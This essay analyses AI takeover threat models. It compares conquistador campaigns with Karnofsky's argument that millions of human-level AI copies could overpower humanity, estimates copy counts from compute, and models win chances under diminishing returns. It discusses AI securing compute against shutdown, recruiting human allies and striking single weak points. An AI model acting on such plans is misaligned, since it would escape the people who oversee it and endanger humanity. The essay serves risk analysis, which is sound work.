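A few hundred Europeans overthrew two empires with millions of inhabitants in the early sixteenth century. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell in 1521. Francisco Pizarro's force of 168 men captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa at Cajamarca in 1532, while an Inca army of tens of thousands camped nearby. The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque took Goa in 1510 and the trading city of Malacca in 1511, each with fewer than 2,000 Europeans.

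In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, who researches how advanced AI might develop, concluded from these campaigns that a small group can take over a much larger society with a modest advantage in technology, combined with an advantage in experience and diplomacy. Cortés's equipment did not look vastly superior. His army had steel, horses and a few cannon, but most of his men fought on foot with hand weapons, as their opponents did. The Europeans had heard about earlier conquests and knew how to exploit local rivalries, whereas the people they met had never dealt with such invaders. Kokotajlo acknowledged that disease had helped in the Americas, but pointed out that Albuquerque had no such help in the Indian Ocean.

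Native allies made up most of the army that conquered Mexico, and historians object most strongly to the idea that a few hundred Spaniards conquered it alone. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), Matthew Restall emphasised disease, divisions among the native peoples and steel weapons. The city-state of Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs, first fought Cortés and then joined him. By the siege of Tenochtitlan in 1521, he had about 900 Spaniards and tens of thousands of native allies, so Spaniards made up at most a few per cent of his army. The allies also carried supplies, dug out causeways and cut off the city's food.

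The events of 1520 show how much the Spaniards depended on their allies. In June the people of Tenochtitlan rose against Cortés and drove him out, killing hundreds of Spaniards in one night. The survivors took refuge in Tlaxcala. Smallpox reached the city that autumn and killed a large part of its population, including the new emperor. Cortés returned the following spring with more allies and Spanish reinforcements, and even then the siege lasted almost three months.

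Political division was at least as important in Peru. Atahualpa had just defeated his half-brother Huáscar in a civil war that followed their father's death, possibly from an epidemic that had spread ahead of the Spaniards. Many people who had supported Huáscar or resented Inca rule helped Pizarro. At Cajamarca, the Spaniards attacked Atahualpa's largely unarmed escort in an enclosed square, and his army outside never joined the fight. Pizarro took Atahualpa hostage, which paralysed the state because its orders came from the top.

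Smallpox played no part in Albuquerque's victories, but his conquests were also much smaller. He took ports that his ships could bombard and supply by sea, where the large armies of inland states struggled to reach him. A local ally, Timoji, encouraged the attack on Goa and supplied men. J. C. Sharman argued in *Empires of the Weak* (2019) that Europeans in Asia had no general military superiority on land in this period and usually depended on the tolerance of much stronger local rulers. Albuquerque failed to take Calicut in 1510 and Aden in 1513.

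Kokotajlo has a good reply to part of this, which is that Cortés won several battles against much larger forces, and gained his most important allies, before smallpox arrived. Cortés was also good at winning allies, so it makes little sense to discount them as luck. But this means he won by taking control of a large coalition that already had its own reasons to fight, not with 500 soldiers alone. The case therefore shows that a small group can gain a great deal of power if it can direct large numbers of other people.

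The famous conquests also leave out the expeditions that failed. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida, and only four of those who went inland survived. Hernando de Soto landed there with about 600 men in 1539 and lost around half of them without conquering anything. Kokotajlo's rough guess is that one or two comparable expeditions failed for every one that succeeded. Even a one-in-three success rate would be remarkable for such small forces, but each attempt would be more likely to fail than succeed.

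### Wars that never happen

Selection also affects the statistics on ordinary wars, because governments seldom fight when they see no hope of winning. Suppose 100 countries each receive a demand from a neighbour ten times as strong. Eighty of them have no special advantage and would lose a war 95 per cent of the time, so they give in. The other 20 have mountains, a powerful ally or a population prepared to resist for decades. They would lose 60 per cent of the time, so they fight. A study of those 20 wars would find that the stronger side won only 60 per cent of them. If all 100 countries had fought, the stronger side would have won 88 times. It gets its way in 92 cases, including the 80 in which the weaker country gave in.

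When Germany invaded Denmark in April 1940, the Danish government surrendered within hours. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania accepted Soviet ultimatums two months later. The Correlates of War list does not count any of these cases as a separate war won by the stronger side, because it includes only wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths. It does include the war in Finland, which rejected Soviet demands in 1939, fought for more than three months and kept its independence, though it lost about a tenth of its territory.

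Using their improved measure of power, Carroll and Kenkel found that conflict was most likely to start when the state that benefited least from the existing arrangement was also by far the stronger. Such a state has both a reason to demand changes and the means to enforce them. If its opponents usually give way before a war starts, its strength brings large gains that a count of victories does not include.

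Strong countries also tend to commit only a small part of their strength. The Congressional Research Service estimates that, in the most expensive year of each war, the Vietnam War cost the United States 2.3 per cent of its GDP and the Second World War more than 35 per cent. If a country has 50 times its opponent's income but spends 2 per cent of it on a war, while the opponent spends 40 per cent, the richer country outspends the poorer one by only 2.5 to 1.

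Records of such wars therefore understate how much the stronger side's resources would help if it used all of them. They may still be a fair guide to the next small war. If voters won't support a larger effort, as Mack argued, the unused resources can't help, and the threat to use them may not be believable.

Some selection effects exaggerate the value of resources instead. Countries often join the side they expect to win, which makes the winner look larger than it was when the outcome was decided. Italy entered the war in June 1940, when France was already collapsing. In early 1945 Turkey, Egypt and several other countries declared war on Germany, partly to qualify for the conference that founded the United Nations.

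## The argument that AI systems could overpower humanity by numbers

A country at war has to raise and train every soldier, but AI systems could add to their numbers by copying themselves. In a 2022 essay, Holden Karnofsky argued that this could let them defeat all of humanity, even if no copy was smarter than a capable person. Bostrom and others had mostly worried about AI far more intelligent than people, which might invent decisive weapons or outwit everyone who tried to stop it.

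### From one model to hundreds of millions

In the essay, Karnofsky assumes that AI systems able to do any job a person can do remotely at a computer are working together to overthrow humanity. He leaves aside why they would do this and asks only whether they could succeed.

His estimate of their numbers relies on the fact that training a model takes far more computation than running it. He assumes that the first human-level model arrives around 2036, takes 10^30 arithmetic operations to train and needs 10^14 operations a second to run. The computation that trained it could then run it for

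10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years

The developer could use the same computation to run 300 million copies for a year each. That is more than 1,000 times the staff of Google or Intel and about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population.

The copies could then earn money and rent more chips, while some of them looked for ways to run more copies on each chip. Karnofsky thinks the population could quickly reach billions. He only sketches the last step, in which the copies secure some of their computing power against shutdown and gather enough equipment and human allies to overpower everyone else, because he thinks the numbers are most of what matters. He suggests that people would be right to worry about a huge population of skilled humans on another planet who were trying to bring down civilisation over the internet.

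The figure of 300 million depends heavily on how much training a human-level model needs. Learning from a token takes a language model about three times as many operations as producing one, so the computation used to train a model on 30 trillion tokens could produce about 90 trillion. If a person thinks at roughly 500 tokens a minute, that is about 340,000 years of thought, around a thousandth of Karnofsky's figure.

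However, the developer still has the chips after training. If training took three months, the same chips could run about 1.4 million such copies continuously. A developer that rented its chips would have to pay for them again, but it could probably raise the money if the model could do skilled work.

### How many copies today's chips could run

Estimates for existing hardware vary with the definition of a worker. Epoch AI's central figure of 7 million digital workers for OpenAI in 2025 comes from counting tokens. Dividing the company's computing power by a common estimate of the human brain's, 10^15 operations a second, gives about 100,000. Using Karnofsky's estimate of 10^14 instead would give about a million.

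The figure of 7 million digital workers covered only the roughly 44 per cent of OpenAI's chips that ran models for users. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. At the same number of workers per chip, all the world's AI chips could have supported roughly 100 million to 160 million digital workers. If the stock of chips tripled again in 2026, as it did in 2025, the total would now be 300 million to 500 million, about the population that Karnofsky imagined for 2036. That growth is plausible because Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that OpenAI's spending on computing power was growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold.

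This is a rough extrapolation from a very uncertain estimate, and it covers only tasks that AI can already do. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), published on a personal website, gives a much lower world total of 6.8 million for early 2026. It counts only the 60 per cent of chips that it assumes are running models. It also reserves a share of a chip for each worker all week, although each works only 40 of the 168 hours. Sharing the chips in shifts could raise the total as much as fourfold.

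Forecasts give even higher numbers. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) expected that at the end of 2027 a leading company would use only 6 per cent of its computing power to run about a million copies of a superintelligent model, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person. Working on separate tasks, those copies would do as much thinking as 50 million people. Dean based the figure on a scenario of very rapid AI progress, so it is weaker evidence than a count of existing chips.

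Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, estimate that better chips, more spending and more efficient software together increase effective computing power about tenfold a year. If that growth continued for ten years, developers could run 10 billion copies of an AI system for every one they can run today, more than the number of people alive.

### Why the copies might be worth less than their number

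The first human-level models may be very expensive to run. In late 2024, OpenAI's o3 model cost about $3,000 per task at its highest setting on a set of puzzles that most people can solve. If a model needed 1,000 times as many tokens as a person to do the same work, Karnofsky's 300 million copies would do the work of only 300,000 people. Memory is also a limit, because each copy needs its own record of the text it has processed, and copies working on long tasks can fill a chip's memory while much of its processing power is idle.

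High running costs would probably delay a large AI population more than prevent it. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, a thousandfold cost disadvantage would disappear in less than three years. Competition between companies also lowers prices, and Genewein and colleagues more cautiously estimate that the underlying cost of computation falls fourfold a year. At that rate, the disadvantage would take five years to disappear. They add that in a contest such as the defence of computer networks, both sides may need the most advanced models, which could use up much of the saving.

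A sudden supply of workers is also hard to use. A company that gained 100 million skilled workers overnight would have to decide what they should all do. Many of their ideas would need factories, clinical trials, regulators' approval and customers. Adding agents to one project can help very little. In one case, 1,024 agents rebuilding a program passed only 1.6 times as many tests as one agent. But the AI copies could earn money on millions of separate jobs without working as one team, and some could manage the others. Companies would also probably introduce them over several years, which would give organisations time to adapt.

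The copies would depend on physical resources that people control. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* estimates that half of the world's 2026 capacity for advanced packaging, the step that joins AI processors to their memory, could support about 75 million digital workers. New power plants take two to ten years to build. Electricity and computation are complementary inputs, so if people can cut off the power, having more copies gives no advantage.

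Amodei calls AI's lack of a body the best counterargument to the idea that a "country of geniuses" could take over the world. He replies that AI could take control of existing robots or build new ones, and that people already do a great deal on behalf of others they have never met. Karnofsky adds that switching off AI might do people great harm once their economies and armed forces relied on it. Both replies are weak for a model that has just finished training in a data centre its developer can still turn off, but they become stronger as people hand over more machines and decisions to AI.

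Copies of the same model also tend to make the same mistakes, so a billion of them may judge an uncertain question only slightly better than a handful of independent workers. An opponent who found a way to mislead or detect one copy could probably use it on the rest. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question whether identical models can gain from working together as a group of different people can.

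Varying the copies would reduce these shared errors, but it could also weaken the common purpose that Karnofsky's argument depends on. The world's AI chips already run many different models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had at most a narrow lead in computing power over Google DeepMind at the end of 2025, and even the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half of the world's total. If only one developer's model turned against people, it would face defenders with more chips than it had.

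Karnofsky responds that a balance of power among companies doesn't help if all their AI systems are willing to cooperate against people. He thinks there is a reasonable chance that systems developed in similar ways would share many goals. That may be true, but nobody has shown it, and small differences in goals could break up an alliance as they do among people. The argument from numbers is much stronger if nearly all AI systems act together than if they are divided.

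### Advantages that a headcount leaves out

Copies of an AI system could run faster than people, which avoids the penalty for parallel work. If strength grows as the number of copies to the power 0.4, making every copy 50 times as fast increases strength as much as having about 18,000 times as many copies, at least for the thinking part of a task.

Copies could also start with everything the original had learned, because developers can duplicate an AI system's memory as well as its program. Genewein and colleagues add that a single AI leader could communicate directly with every member of a large organisation, which would reduce the need for levels of management. These advantages would make coordination easier, so exponents measured in human organisations may be too low for AI. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions or billions of fast copies would amount to superintelligence,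 even if each were only as smart as a person.

Diminishing returns apply to humanity as well. If 300 million AI copies faced 5 billion people of working age, they would have 6 per cent of humanity's numbers. If each side's strength grew as its numbers to the power 0.4, and the sides were otherwise equal, the copies would have 32 per cent of humanity's strength. A low exponent therefore helps the outnumbered side, which at first would probably be the AI side.

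Most people would also take no direct part in the conflict. Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI companies employ around 10,000 people. A few million AI copies could outnumber those employees several hundred to one while remaining far fewer than humanity.

People might be divided, too. Under Lanchester's square law, ten equal armies that fight one after another have a tenth of the fighting strength they would have as a single force. Countries would have an unusually strong reason to unite against an AI population that threatened them all. But they would have to recognise the threat in time and trust each other enough to act, and they have often failed to do so on other global problems.

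AI systems could also recruit people, as Cortés recruited most of the army that took Tenochtitlan. Human helpers could supply the physical labor, property and legal standing that AI copies lack. The number of copies is therefore a less useful measure of strength, since a small AI population with many human allies might be more dangerous than a large one with none.

### Combining the two exponents

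Suppose an AI population grows from 30,000 copies to 300 million, a 10,000-fold increase, while its opponents stay as strong as before. If its effective strength is proportional to its numbers to the power 0.4, its strength grows by a factor of 10,000^0.4, or about 40. With a decisiveness of 1, its odds of winning also grow by a factor of about 40.

Its chance of winning rises from 50 to 98 per cent if the starting odds are even, and from 0.1 to about 4 per cent if they are 1 to 1,000.

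The table assumes that the AI side had a thousandth of its opponents' strength before it grew, because the opponents held nearly all the weapons, factories and power stations. The last three columns give the AI side's chance of winning after the 10,000-fold increase.

| Scaling exponent | AI side's strength divided by its opponents' | Chance if decisiveness is 0.5 | If it is 1 | If it is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
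| 0.2 | 0.006 | 7% | 0.6% | 0.004% |
| 0.4 | 0.04 | 17% | 4% | 0.2% |
| 0.7 | 0.63 | 44% | 39% | 28% |
| 1 | 10 | 76% | 91% | 99% |

These exponents and the starting gap of a thousand to one are illustrative. Nobody has measured the returns to numbers in a conflict between people and AI systems, so readers can't use the table to estimate the risk of such a conflict.

Growth raises the AI side's chance of winning in every case, but makes it the favourite only if the scaling exponent is above 0.75, the value at which a 10,000-fold increase closes a thousandfold gap. Higher decisiveness helps whichever side is stronger. With a scaling exponent of 0.4, growth multiplies the AI side's odds by about 40 if decisiveness is 1 and by about 1,600 if it is 2. But the higher decisiveness also lowers the starting odds from 1 to 1,000 to 1 to a million, so the AI side's chance after growth is 0.2 per cent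 instead of 4 per cent.

Changing the other assumptions can matter just as much. If the AI side starts with a tenth of its opponents' strength, an exponent of 0.4 is enough to give it an 80 per cent chance of winning when decisiveness is 1. If it starts with a thousandth but each copy also works 50 times as fast, its chance is about 67 per cent, provided the extra speed helps with every task. If its opponents have AI systems that multiply at the same rate and bring them the same gain in strength, the ratio of strengths doesn't change and its chance stays at 0.1 per cent.

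### When crossing a threshold is enough

A contest success function compares the strengths of two sides, but some disasters may require only a fixed amount of effort, however strong humanity is as a whole. If a task needs *S* times the strength of one copy, and strength grows as numbers to the power *a*, then

copies needed = S^(1/a)

For a task that needs 1,000 times the strength of one copy, proportional returns would require 1,000 copies. An exponent of 0.7 would require about 19,000, and an exponent of 0.4 about 32 million. A population of 300 million could therefore succeed despite steeply diminishing returns. With an exponent of 0.2, the task would take 10^15 copies, far more than anyone could run. Adding copies also can't make up for an ability that every copy lacks, or shorten a series of physical steps that have to happen in order.

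If AI systems needed a minimum number of copies to overpower humanity, adding copies would help only until they reached that number. If the threshold were 32 million, 20 million copies would not be enough, and 3 billion would have no advantage over 300 million. It would then be more useful to ask whether there are enough copies than whether twice as many are twice as dangerous.

The threshold may be low if an attacker can choose where to strike. Suppose people have to protect 100 places, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of failing under attack. At least one will almost certainly fail, but there is practically no chance that half will.

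An attacker who can cause a catastrophe through any single failure has a much easier task than one who must take control of most of the world. Most single failures, such as the loss of a power station, would be serious but local, and defenders can keep backups and isolate the parts that still work. Defenders are less safe if every site has the same flaw, because many sites could then fail together.

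Sublinear returns can also give people more time. If the AI population grows tenfold a year, it takes about four and a half years to get from 1,000 copies to 32 million. With an exponent of 0.4, defenders could keep the task out of reach during those years by making it about 2.5 times as hard each year, compared with ten times as hard under proportional returns.
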